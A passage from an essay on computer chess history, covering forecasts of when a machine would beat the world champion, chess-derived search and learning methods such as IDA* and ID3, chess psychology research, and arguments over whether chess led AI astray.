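The best-known forecast after Simon's was McCarthy's, made in August 1968 at a party in Edinburgh during a workshop on machine intelligence. After losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls thinking that McCarthy had no idea how hard chess was. Levy offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary of £895. McCarthy called across the room to Donald Michie, who asked to take half the bet.

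Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, was even more confident and wanted to bet on five years. Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert, so they bet £250 on the original ten-year terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, bet another £250, and in about 1974 Michie raised his share by £250. By then Levy stood to win or lose £1,250.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, the latest Northwestern program, in a soundproof booth at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. He chose quiet moves whose purpose lay far beyond the program's search depth. He nearly lost the first game this way but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth game he tried a sharp, unsound opening to see what would happen, and lost badly. He returned to quiet play in the fifth game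 and won it, taking the match 3½–1½.

A score of 70 percent corresponds to a lead of about 150 rating points, though five games are far too few for a good estimate. Levy thought the program was at least 200 points weaker than he was. Everyone who had bet against him paid except Kozdrowicki.

Levy won a second bet, a five-year one for $1,000, by beating Cray Blitz in 1984. In December 1989 Deep Thought beat him 4–0, as he had predicted it would. McCarthy, Michie and Papert had expected a computer to beat him by 1978. It took eleven years longer, and Levy was a much easier opponent than the world champion.

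But Levy had also been wrong, by underestimating computers. In about 1973 he speculated that no program would gain the International Master title before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He was technically right about the title, since FIDE did not award titles to computers, but Deep Thought showed that he was badly wrong about how strong programs would become. Levy had changed his mind long before Deep Thought. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* sets the old statement beside a 1979 interview in which he was certain that a computer would become a "terrifyingly good" champion.

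### The specialists' guesses

In 1984 a panel at a computing conference in San Francisco discussed when a computer would be the unassailed expert on chess. Marsland, who was on the panel, lists the answers in his history in the collection that Thompson prefaced. Monty Newborn, who organized the computer tournaments, said it would take five years. Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt, the programmers of Bebe and Cray Blitz, expected it around the end of the century. Thompson said only that it was bound to happen eventually. Marsland himself answered "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

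Two years later, in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) plotted how well programs had performed against people each year and fitted a straight line. Accounts differ on when the line reached the champion's level. Levy told the Computer History Museum in 2005 that it gave 1997 and was "spot on". But Phelps and Whitley (1993), in an online discussion titled *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, give the date as 1994, citing a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn. The 1993 account is better evidence because nobody could yet have adjusted the date to fit the result.

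The same book reported a survey taken at the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton. Forty-three computer scientists and strong players said when they thought a program would defeat the world champion. The median answer was about 2000, and the mean, excluding people who answered "never", was 2005. Hsu said 1994, and Levy, despite his own graph, said 2014.

McCarthy gave two forecasts that year. In his Edmonton lecture, he remarked that the best program might beat the champion in 1992, but prefaced this with "Who knows". He was more careful in his notes on making computer chess more scientific, where he thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware, probably including special chess hardware, would defeat the champion under normal match conditions within ten years. This second forecast was right about the date, the conditions and the method. When Kasparov was asked in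 1989 whether a computer would ever be champion, he answered "Ridiculous!" and said no machine would ever beat him. The following year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the rise in programs' ratings and predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that a computer would defeat the champion by 1998.

At the 1991 panel summarized by Levinson and colleagues, Marsland no longer said "never". He expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a twelve-game match within 25, because cheap computers were getting faster and gaining memory. Schaeffer thought conventional methods would not win a match "for a long time to come". He said it was still easy to set up a position that a program did not understand, even if its computer ran a thousand times faster. Only a year earlier, he and Marsland had written in their foreword to the collection that defeating Kasparov might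 take "a few years".

Hyatt became more pessimistic as the event approached. He had said 2000 in the Edmonton survey, but in 1993 he moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. His main example was a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, that had no friendly pawn beside it to help defend it. Hyatt could usually tell by looking whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program could not search far enough to find out. He had also seen a program keep a rook on the seventh rank because its rules gave a large bonus for that, although there were no pawns there to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere.

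The last of these forecasts was the quickest to fail. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling his introductory AI class, after Kasparov won the 1996 match, that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. Deep Blue won the rematch about fifteen months after the first match.

### Scoring the forecasts

The table compares the main forecasts of a computer beating the champion or taking the title with Deep Blue's victory in May 1997.

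| Year made | Forecaster | Forecast | Grounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | By 1967 | Speed of research | 30 years too early |
| 1963 | Horowitz and Rothenberg | Not for centuries, without an extremely fast computer | Speed needed | Condition not met |
| About 1973 | Levy | Only in science fiction | None recorded | Wrong |
| 1984 | Newborn | 1989 | None recorded | 8 years too early |
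| 1984 | Scherzer and Hyatt | About 2000 | None recorded | 3 years too late |
| 1984 | Thompson | Eventually | None recorded | Right, but no date |
| 1984 | Marsland | Never, or not until the limits of human skill are known | None recorded | No date to score |
| 1986 | Levy's graph | 1994 | Rating trend | 3 years too early |
| 1989 | McCarthy, lecture | Perhaps 1992 | Programs' recent progress | 5 years too early |
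| 1989 | McCarthy, notes | Plausible by 1999 | Known techniques and faster hardware | Right |
| 1989 | Hsu | 1994 | None recorded | 3 years too early |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, median | About 2000 | Varied | 3 years too late |
| 1989 | Levy | 2014 | None recorded | 17 years too late |
| 1989 | Kasparov | Never | Machines lack intuition and imagination | Wrong |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | By 1998 | Rating trend | Right |
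| 1991 | Marsland | By 2016 | Cheaper, faster computers | Right, by 19 years |
| 1991 | Schaeffer | Not by conventional methods for a long time | Positions that programs misunderstood | It took 6 years |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | Gaps in programs' chess knowledge | 13–23 years too late |
| 1996 | McDermott | Many years away | Kasparov's win in 1996 | It took 15 months |

People often draw three lessons from this history: early forecasts expected success too soon, specialists became too cautious near the end, and anyone who extended the rating trend did well. The first is only half true, because before 1980 the AI researchers were too optimistic but most of the chess players were too pessimistic. Very few early forecasts exist to judge by, either. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that most early AI publications gave no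 timetable, and that doubters may have had less reason to write one down. The optimism of the few forecasts that people remember may therefore not be typical.

Some of the later forecasts were too cautious, but far from all of them. Hsu expected the win too soon, and the median guess at Edmonton was only three years late. Schaeffer and Hyatt were right about the programs' weaknesses but wrong to assume that programmers had to cure them before a machine could win. Winter had suggested in 1989 that programs might calculate so well that their poor long-range planning would hardly matter. Hyatt was partly right about what the machine needed, because the Deep Blue team did add a great deal of chess knowledge, but adding it did not take until 2010.

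Earlier failed forecasts also made people wary of predicting fast progress. Levy recalls that he did not expect Deep Blue to improve enough between the two matches, because he had spent years watching people predict progress faster than it came. By 1997, those past errors had become a bad guide to how fast chess computers would improve.

The case for extending the rating trend rests on only two forecasts, Levy's graph and Kurzweil's book, and they are hardly independent because both drew on the rise in programs' ratings. A rough calculation suggests that they were not just lucky. In 1989 Kasparov's rating was about 350 points above Deep Thought's. At the long-run gain of about 50 points a year, a machine would have caught him in 1996. Adding the 200 points that Hsu and Campbell allowed for his preparation moves the date to 2000. The trend was good enough to rule out both 1992 and 2014, but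 not to pick the exact year.

The accuracy of these forecasts also depends on treating 1997 as the year a computer overtook the world champion. Deep Blue won that year's match by a single point, after Kasparov played two opening moves in the wrong order in the last game. Levy (1997), reviewing two decades of forecasts, placed the machine among the top four players in the world but did not claim that it was clearly the best. Over the next six years, programs drew one match with the new champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and two with Kasparov. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's strongest players, 5½–½, and Levy thought that within a year or two no grandmaster could win a match against a top program.

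Several forecasters were answering a harder question than who would win the 1997 match. The 1984 panel discussed an "unassailed" expert, and Hyatt believed the Edmonton survey was about a match to become world champion. If computers gained lasting superiority in about 2006, Levy's graph was twelve years early and the survey's mean of 2005 was one year early. Extending the trend predicted the first victory well, but averaging many opinions better predicted when people could no longer compete.

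### How the machine would win

Some forecasters who got the date wrong also got the method wrong. When McCarthy sent Levy his cheque in 1978, he wrote that he didn't mind losing the bet. He had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program and was sorry that the real progress had come from brute force. Simon and Newell had based their forecast on programs that used rules of thumb as people do.

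By 1989 McCarthy expected brute force to win first and better ideas to come later. He wrote that "factors of thousands and even millions in search efficiency await us". The gain in efficiency from Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 was in that range, but much of it came from better ways of skipping branches rather than from the more humanlike reasoning McCarthy had hoped for.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov also tests Schaeffer's argument about a thousandfold speed-up. The machine examined less than 300 times as many positions a second as Deep Thought had. It probably still misunderstood some positions that a club player could handle, but Kasparov had to reach such a position during a game, and he managed that less often than Schaeffer's argument implied.

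Dreyfus had attacked the methods of AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that a good player first zeroes in on the interesting part of a position and only then counts out possible moves, and that programs could do only the counting. His loss to MacHack did not refute this argument. Muehlhauser later judged the report's criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, although he concedes that he had fifty years of hindsight. He also notes that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant impossible with the programming methods of the time.

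That looseness mattered a great deal in chess. Programs that tried to zero in as people do mostly failed, which fits Dreyfus's criticism. A digital computer then beat the champion largely by counting. Dreyfus had identified something that people do and programs did not, but a machine did not need it to win.

### What the win would mean

Simon had expected a successful chess machine to reach the core of human thought. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also linked chess to general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

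He changed his mind in February 1996, after Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match with Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the *New York Times*. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

McDermott, writing just after the 1997 match, used the same comparison to argue almost the reverse. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He agreed that the machine was not intelligent in general, since it could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that it had no intelligence because it searched blindly. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down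 into steps that are not themselves intelligent. In his example, people would call it insight if a grandmaster unconsciously compared a position with 10,000 others, but would call it blind if a computer made the same comparisons one by one.

McDermott's argument shows that simple steps don't rule out intelligence, but not that Deep Blue's steps resemble a grandmaster's, and he thought they probably did not. He called the machine "a little bit" intelligent. Hofstadter narrowed what he meant by thinking, while McDermott went some way towards admitting that machines can think. Shannon had foreseen both responses in 1950.

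Predictions about chess itself varied just as much. Botvinnik told an audience in 1968 that successful machine play might rank not far below the discovery of fire, and that a hundred times more young people would study the game. McCarthy expected much less upheaval, writing in 1989 that people would keep playing chess, just as they still ran races after bicycles and cars were invented, and would use programs to analyse positions and train. Smyslov had said in 1963 that no machine could outplay a person. In 2004 he was using a computer to check what he had considered one of his best games, and when it found one mistake after another, he said, "Yes, the computer can outdo anyone now."

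## What did chess research give to other work?

Shannon wanted chess to lead to methods for other problems, so one way to judge the research is by what people outside chess took from it. But some techniques in chess programs came from other fields, and researchers would probably have found others soon even without chess, so not all of them count as contributions from chess research.

### From the chess clock to sliding puzzles

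Alpha-beta pruning influenced AI mostly through theory. *AI Game-Playing Techniques* (Nau, 1999) summarizes a 1998 panel, chaired by Nau, on whether game-playing techniques were useful outside games. It reports that early research on alpha-beta helped lay the foundation for AI's theories of heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to decide where to look. Those theories proved useful in many areas, but alpha-beta itself works only on problems with an opponent, and most have none. Alpha-beta also didn't depend on chess, since checkers poses the same search problem.

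Iterative deepening, which searches one ply deep, then two, then three, was useful well beyond games. Reinefeld and Marsland (1993) write in *Enhanced Iterative-Deepening Search* that chess programmers turned to it in the late 1960s because tournament games have time limits and they couldn't predict how long a search to a given depth would take. Korf (1985) showed in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* that it also solved the problem of running short of memory.

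Suppose a program must find the shortest solution to a puzzle. Breadth-first search examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. It finds a shortest solution, but it has to store each layer of positions to produce the next. Korf pointed out that a computer with room for a million positions, generating a million a minute, would fill its memory in one minute. Depth-first search follows one line to its end before trying another, so it stores only the current line. But someone has to choose a depth limit. If the limit is too low, the program finds no solution, and if it is too high, the program may waste a great deal of time and return a needlessly long one.

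Iterative deepening finds a shortest solution while using as little memory as depth-first search. As in chess, the repeated searches add little work unless each position leads to very few others.

Korf then applied the idea to A*, a standard method for finding cheapest routes. A* gives each position a total, f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. It always continues from the position with the lowest total, so it has to keep a large number of positions in memory. Korf's version, IDA* (iterative-deepening A*), puts a limit on f instead of on depth:

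1. Set the limit to the value of h at the starting position.
2. Search depth-first, and drop any line whose total goes over the limit.
3. If this finds no solution, raise the limit to the lowest total that went over it, and start again.

As long as h never overestimates the remaining cost, the first solution IDA* finds is a cheapest one.

Korf tested it on the Fifteen Puzzle, in which the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four tray with one empty square. He calculated h by adding up how many squares each tile was from its proper place. Each slide moves one tile one square nearer to its place or further from it, so f either stays the same or rises by two. If the estimate at the start is 41, the limits are 41, 43, 45 and so on.

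IDA* solved all 100 random starting positions of the Fifteen Puzzle, taking a median of 30 minutes of computer time per position. The solutions averaged 53 moves, and the longest took 66. A* solved none of them because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 positions. These were the first published shortest solutions for random positions of the puzzle.

Korf found the first documented use of iterative deepening in Slate and Atkin's Chess 4.5, but he was sure that people had rediscovered it many times. The Chessprogramming wiki traces the first mention of it to de Groot's book on how people choose chess moves. The computer scientist Judea Pearl suggested applying it to A*, a combination known as IDA*, and Berliner and a colleague were working on a similar algorithm at the same time as Korf. AI textbooks of the early 1980s either left iterative deepening out or discussed it only for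 two-player games. Chess therefore probably brought IDA* forward by some years, but someone would very likely have found it anyway.

Chess programmers' memory tables, called transposition tables, were useful too. Reinefeld and Marsland added them and other chess techniques to IDA*, and the best combination more than halved the number of positions it visited in the Fifteen Puzzle. They also tried the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There the tables cut the number of positions by 73 percent and the running time by 72 percent. The problem was a good test of the tables, but Reinefeld and Marsland said they would normally prefer established methods designed for it.

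### Solving endgames backwards

An endgame database begins with a list of every arrangement of a few pieces, with each side to move. A program first marks all the checkmates. It then marks a position as a win if the winning side can move from it to a marked position, and as a loss if every move by the losing side leads to a marked position. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions. The remaining positions are draws.

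The mathematical idea came from outside chess. Richard Bellman of the RAND Corporation had published a book in 1957 on dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and reusing the answers. He applied it to chess in a 1965 paper that accompanies *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (Haworth, 2020). He gave each position a value of 1 if White wins, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if White loses. With White to move, the value is:

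f(position) = max over White's moves of [min over Black's replies of f(next position)]

The equation is minimax with exact results instead of estimates. Bellman said it was useless for computing the whole game because there were too many positions, but he saw a way to solve most endings with only kings and pawns. Kings can return to earlier squares, but pawn moves and captures can't be undone, so each one leads to a new arrangement of pawns and rules out the earlier ones. Each arrangement allows at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 placements of the two kings. The computer can solve the later arrangements first and use the results to solve the earlier ones.

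Chess players had also been working backwards by hand. The Harvard mathematician Elkies (2001) places Thompson's databases in a long history of such analysis by people and computers. He argues that the databases made a particularly significant contribution to endgame studies, which are composed positions in which the solver must find a win or a draw. This contribution was to chess rather than to other fields.

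Bellman predicted that checkers would be completely solvable within ten years. In 2007 Schaeffer's group finally proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. Their checkers program, Chinook, had needed new parallel methods for storing and retrieving information, and Nau reports that by 1998 these methods were being used in DNA sequencing. No one on the panel reported as practical a result for chess databases.

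An endgame database gives the right answer for each position but no general rule. At the 1991 panel summarized by Levinson and colleagues, Marsland listed deriving sound endgame rules from a perfect database as an open problem. Michie had set a related problem more than ten years earlier, and the method that solved it became one of the most successful in machine learning.

### Decision trees from a rook ending

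In Michie's problem, one side has a king and a rook and the other has a king and a knight. A program had to decide, using only features of the position and no search, whether the side with the knight would lose within a fixed number of plies. Quinlan developed ID3 in response and describes it in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986). ID3 learns a decision tree from examples. Each step in the tree is a single test, and each result leads either to another test or to a verdict.

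ID3 chooses its questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the verdict. For a set with p positive and n negative examples, the uncertainty in bits is:

I(p, n) = −[p/(p+n)] log₂[p/(p+n)] − [n/(p+n)] log₂[n/(p+n)]

The uncertainty is 1 bit if the examples are split evenly between two verdicts and zero if they all have the same verdict. Each question divides the examples into groups. ID3 averages the uncertainty in those groups, weighted by size, and subtracts that average from the original uncertainty to get the question's information gain. It splits the examples on the question with the largest gain, then repeats the process within each group.

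Quinlan illustrated the rule with 14 Saturday mornings, of which nine were suitable for some activity and five were not. The uncertainty is 0.940 bits. Asking about the outlook divides the mornings like this:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The weighted average is 0.694 bits, so testing the outlook gains 0.246. Testing humidity would gain 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 tests the outlook first. Overcast mornings need no further test. ID3 then tests humidity on sunny mornings and wind on rainy ones, which is enough to classify all 14 mornings correctly.

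For large collections, ID3 starts with a random sample and builds a tree that fits it. It tests the tree on the remaining examples, adds some of the misclassified ones to the sample, and builds a new tree. Quinlan reports that this produced correct trees after only a few rounds for collections of up to 30,000 examples.

In one of Quinlan's chess tests, describing 1.4 million positions by 49 yes-or-no features produced only 715 different descriptions. He trained ID3 on a random fifth of these descriptions, and the resulting decision trees classified more than 84 percent of the rest correctly. Always choosing the more common answer would have been right about 65 percent of the time.

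Quinlan also used a version of this task to test how errors in the data affected ID3. Chess was convenient because the original data had no errors, so he knew exactly how many he had added. When he gave each feature a 5 percent chance of being replaced by a random value, the trees got 11.9 percent of cases wrong. When he did the same to the verdicts instead, the trees got only 2.6 percent wrong. He found that if the data would be very noisy in use, it was better to train on equally noisy data than on clean data.

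Other researchers built on ID3 for image recognition and medical diagnosis, and companies sold software descended from it. Westinghouse said one such product had raised revenue from a nuclear fuel application by more than $10 million a year. That figure comes from a letter quoted in a journal, so it is weaker evidence than Quinlan's experiments, but people were clearly using the method well outside chess.

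Chess supplied the problem for ID3, but much of the method came from elsewhere. ID3 grew out of the Concept Learning System, which the psychologist Earl Hunt and his colleagues described in 1966. That system chose questions by looking several steps ahead, similarly to minimax. Following a suggestion from Peter Gacs, Quinlan replaced this search, the part of the method that most resembled a chess program, with the information measure. This change made the method practical for a hard chess problem.

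The chess data also could not reveal that information gain tends to favour features with many possible values, because every feature in the data was a yes-or-no question. Researchers in Ivan Bratko's group noticed this bias in a medical problem, where information gain ranked the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, above features that specialists considered more relevant.

### Learning from one example

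ID3 needs many examples, but a chess player can learn a tactic from a single game. In the 1980s researchers tried to give programs this ability through explanation-based learning. The program uses its stored knowledge to explain why one example worked, then keeps only the facts used in that explanation.

Suppose a white knight attacks both Black's king and queen. Black has to answer the check, and White then takes the queen. The explanation for this loss depends on the double attack and on Black having no reply that both answers the check and saves the queen, but not on the exact squares or most of the other pieces. The program can drop those details and store a general rule for forks, which it can use in positions that look quite different.

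Levinson and colleagues cite several such studies, including Steven Minton's 1984 work on learning plans from single examples. Chess suited this research because its rules are a complete and correct theory of the game. But explaining a move from the rules can require an enormous search, because the program has to show that every reply fails. Prasad Tadepalli tried to address this problem in his 1989 paper on "lazy" explanation-based learning.

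Chess therefore gave researchers a clear example of a problem that also occurs elsewhere, in which a program knows all the rules but can't work out their consequences in time. Other researchers were developing explanation-based learning on stories and calculus problems at about the same time, so chess wasn't the method's only source. Levinson complained that chess studies of this sort used only small parts of the game, and so largely avoided the question of whether the methods would be fast enough for all of it.

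### What players see

Chess had a much larger influence on psychology. In his think-aloud studies of the 1930s and 1940s, de Groot found that grandmasters did not look further ahead than club players. He also showed players an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Stronger players remembered more pieces.

In 1973 William Chase and Simon tested whether chess masters simply had better memories. They showed a master, a Class A player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds. The master could then replace about 16 pieces, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players remembered only a few pieces.

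Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A castled king with its pawns might be one chunk to a master but several separate pieces to a beginner. If both can hold only a few chunks in mind, the master will remember many more pieces. Random positions contain few familiar groups, so the master loses this advantage. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote MAPP, a program that simulated this process and accurately reproduced the differences in recall between players.

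In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed experiments with random positions and found that strong players usually remembered somewhat more than weak ones. The difference was much smaller than with real positions, and the early studies had tested too few people to detect it reliably. This fits the chunk theory quite well, because even a random position contains some familiar patterns by chance, and a master knows more patterns. Gobet and Simon also proposed that masters have larger structures, called templates, with slots for details that vary from game to game.

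Chess skill also involves more than memory. In 1982 Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds tested players on positions that stronger players recalled no better than weaker ones, and the stronger players still chose better moves. Later studies qualified de Groot's result about depth, finding that stronger players do tend to search somewhat deeper, but the difference is far too small to explain how much better they play.

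In *The impact of chess research on cognitive science*, Charness (1992) tried to measure how far this work spread. By 1989 other publications had cited de Groot's book about 250 times and Chase and Simon's article about 350 times. Of 14 recent textbooks on cognitive psychology, ten cited de Groot and 11 cited Chase and Simon. Yet psychologists published an average of only 3.5 journal articles a year that were mainly about chess. Charness studied chess himself and took the textbooks from shelves near him, but the citation counts are strong evidence that people outside chess research were reading these studies.

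Psychologists also used methods from chess research to study other skills. The recall test gave similar results with bridge players, music students, electronics technicians and basketball players, but it did not show the same simple effect in volleyball or medical diagnosis. De Groot's example helped make thinking aloud respectable again as a method in North American psychology, where behaviourists had distrusted people's reports of their own thoughts. Elo ratings let psychologists put a number on the difference in skill between two chess players, whereas no comparable scale existed for physicists.

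Chess also helped researchers separate expertise from general ability. In 1978 Michelene Chi found that skilled child players remembered chess positions better than less skilled adults, while the adults remembered more digits. Charness argued that chess research showed experts are "made, not born", since even grandmasters needed thousands of hours of practice. But Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli later found that some players needed about eight times as much practice as others to become masters, so practice can't be the only thing that matters.

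Chess was probably more necessary to this work than to IDA* or ID3, because few other activities combined a difficult mental task, players of every level and a precise measure of skill. But most of the evidence came from watching people play, and psychologists could have collected it even if nobody had built a chess machine. Simon learned about human thinking from chess, as he had hoped, but not from programs like the one that beat Kasparov.

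Charness thought the psychology of chess also influenced AI, by moving researchers away from general-purpose search and towards large amounts of specialized knowledge. Chess programmers, meanwhile, were coming to rely more on search and less on specialized knowledge.

### Was it worth the effort?

David Wilkins, who wrote PARADISE, called his contribution to the 1991 panel "Chess Was Good for AI Research". He credited chess with search techniques, endgame databases, chunking and work on the value of information. The work on the value of information came from the statistician I. J. Good, who used chess to study how thinking longer can change a player's judgement without new evidence. Wilkins believed chess had been productive because it was simple to set up, complex to reason about and easy to score.

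He used the past tense in his title deliberately. He thought faster hardware had made chess less useful, because brute force now worked so well. He preferred Go, and thought it would be better still to hold a tournament in which programs received the rules of a new game at the start of a match, so that their programmers could not tune them for it in advance.

Schaeffer told the same panel that chess research had made three important contributions: it had shown how far brute force could go, produced iterative deepening, and exposed standard AI methods as too slow for demanding real-time work. He also mentioned "other, lesser contributions" but said it was not clear that the results justified the effort.

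The two men disagreed mainly about whether chess had produced enough, and less about what it had produced. Neither measured the effort spent on chess, which seems to have been only a small part of AI research. A handful of widely used ideas could justify that effort. But Schaeffer was thinking of thirty years of work on chess programs, much of it spent making them slightly faster, and few of those improvements were useful elsewhere.

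At the 1998 panel, Schaeffer was still disappointed that a program's strength depended so heavily on search depth. He, Wilkins and David Fotland, who wrote a Go program, all said that minimax had limited uses outside games. Fotland added that search was the smallest part of most game programs. Most of the work went into knowledge of the particular game, which was no use for anything else. Deep Blue's thousands of evaluation features were certainly no use outside chess.

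The panel's best examples of useful game research came from other games:

- Gerald Tesauro's learning program for backgammon inspired work on scheduling for the space shuttle, controlling lifts, assigning mobile phone channels and running assembly lines.
- Nau and Stephen Smith had to extend existing planning methods to handle uncertainty and several players in bridge. The same methods then helped with planning how to manufacture products.

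Most of the panelists thought that games had been useful for developing ideas but that several of the best ideas had little to do with minimax. That supports research on games in general more than research on chess. In backgammon the dice add so many branches that deep search takes a lot of computation, and in bridge the players can't see each other's cards. Researchers had to find methods other than faster search, and those methods were easier to use in other work.

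An audience member asked whether it would have been better to work on the practical problems from the start. The panelists answered that games had caught their imagination, and that real applications contain so many details that researchers can spend most of their time on things unrelated to the idea they want to test. This is a fair defence of starting with a game, though a weaker reason to stay with the same one for decades.

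### Tournaments as experiments

Marsland thought AI should copy the way chess programmers tested their work. At the 1991 panel, he described twenty years of computer championships as a series of experiments that had proved progress and clearly identified the methods that worked. He saw no reason why theorem-proving and translation programs shouldn't compete in the same way. Frey made a similar case that year, calling computer chess "excellent empirical science" and a useful model for AI. He thought the competitions had shown that stored experience could sometimes work better than step-by-step reasoning from logical rules.

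Tournaments exposed bad programs even when their designers had good arguments for them. Berliner could explain why CAPS-II should improve with more knowledge, but it still played worse than its rivals. Researchers in theorem proving and planning began holding their own competitions in the 1990s. Chess was an early example but not the only possible model, since Marsland himself noted that direct comparison was already standard in pattern recognition.

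But he overstated how well tournaments identify good methods. Tournament results depend on the whole program, its computer and a good deal of luck. When Cray Blitz won a championship on a supercomputer, the result couldn't show how much its search, chess knowledge and hardware each contributed. Thompson's experiments with Belle were a much better way to judge a method because he varied only the search depth.

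## What is the case that chess led AI astray?

McCarthy reviewed a history of computer chess in *Science* less than four weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In the review, *AI as Sport* (1997), he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for racing. They would have learned some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

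McCarthy was criticizing chess programmers, but other critics have argued that chess misdirected AI as a whole. McCarthy's criticism holds if the programmers gave up promising ideas because those ideas would have lost them games. The broader criticism needs evidence that people who didn't write chess programs changed which problems they worked on, or how they worked on them, because of chess.

McCarthy objected to what programmers had done with chess, but he wanted more problems like it, so his criticism is weak support for the broader charge that chess led AI astray. In *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) complained that people often told AI researchers to concentrate on industrial, military or social problems when the field still had so much basic science to do. He proposed a set of "toy problems" for that science, some of them from chess.

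### Three habits of human players

In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy named three things human players do that he thought programs would need for problems harder than chess. Early programs did two of them, until programmers began "substituting computer power for thought".

McCarthy's weakest example is the practice of looking only at promising moves, which he said ended around 1969. He conceded that programs improved as a result, because the early filters sometimes threw away good moves. He added in a footnote that, according to someone who had contacted him, Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in the tree. Programmers later returned to the idea with safer methods, null-move pruning and late move reductions, which became standard in strong programs.

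Of McCarthy's three examples, the habit of reasoning by analogy supports him best. An early Soviet program could notice that a move resembled one that had failed in a parallel position, and skip it unless something had changed to rescue it. McCarthy wrote that programs without this ability spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times each. Kaissa's programmers had found that checking whether an analogy held could take as long as searching again, which was a good reason to be wary. But at the 1991 panel, Marsland found it remarkable that nobody had significantly improved the method in 15 years, or even tried simple forms of it in a serious program. He thought it would almost certainly work on other problems that involve searching a tree of decisions. The killer and history heuristics used a little of the same idea by remembering which moves had worked elsewhere, but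 only to decide what to search first.

The third habit was to divide the board. A player may study the king's side and the queen's side separately and then consider how they affect each other. McCarthy said nobody knew how to make a computer do this effectively. He imagined chess on an 8-by-32 board, where people would play almost as well as usual but programs could no longer search deeply.

A rough calculation suggests that he was right about the search. If the wide board offered 160 legal moves a turn instead of 40, alpha-beta with perfect move ordering and Deep Blue's 40 billion positions a move would reach about nine plies instead of 13, and those nine would have to cover a board four times as large. But nobody held tournaments on a wide board, and on the ordinary one programmers could win without solving the problem that McCarthy most wanted them to solve.

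### What a tournament rewarded

McCarthy had explained this in his 1989 notes on making computer chess more scientific, writing that sport and commerce had overshadowed the research and that the tournament schedule suggested a time horizon of one to three years. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had run its North American championship since 1970, and the world championship began in 1974. The first was held every year and the second about every three years, which matches McCarthy's range. He also blamed funding agencies that wanted technological results within two years, a pressure that affected all of AI.

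In the panel report by Levinson and colleagues, Schaeffer said that because faster programs played better, people worked on short-term projects, such as making a move generator 10 percent faster, and sacrificed long-term ones, such as programs that learn.

If the move generator takes half of a program's running time, making the generator 10 percent faster speeds up the whole program by about 5 percent. At 200 rating points a ply, that is worth about five points, far too few to notice in a tournament of four or five games. But the programmer could measure the speedup the same afternoon with a timing test, and Thompson's experiments with Belle had already shown that speed raised ratings. The change also carried little risk, since the program would choose the same moves at the same depth. Ten successive 10 percent speedups of the whole program would make it 2.6 times as fast and add about 100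 points.

A programmer who chose learning faced a very different few years:

1. The program began with little knowledge of chess, so it lost to ordinary programs.
2. Its author had to work out whether the learning method was bad, the program couldn't represent the right ideas, or it just hadn't played enough games.
3. If the program did learn something useful, applying that knowledge took time, which cost it search depth.
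4. The next tournament arrived before the author had solved these problems.

Morph, Levinson's learning program, was still at an early stage after three years of development. A program whose method needed ten years to develop might have had to lose ten North American championships in the meantime.

Ensmenger adds that minimax programs were easy to start with and hard to break. Microchess fit in 1,024 bytes of memory. A hobbyist could adjust the evaluation function, play some games and keep whatever helped, without changing the search. Newcomers therefore tended to improve the existing design instead of looking for another.

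He also thinks prizes narrowed the field. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, which rewarded winning by any method. But by then Slate and Atkin had given up selective search and Belle was running, so the prize may have strengthened the preference for brute force but came too late to create it.

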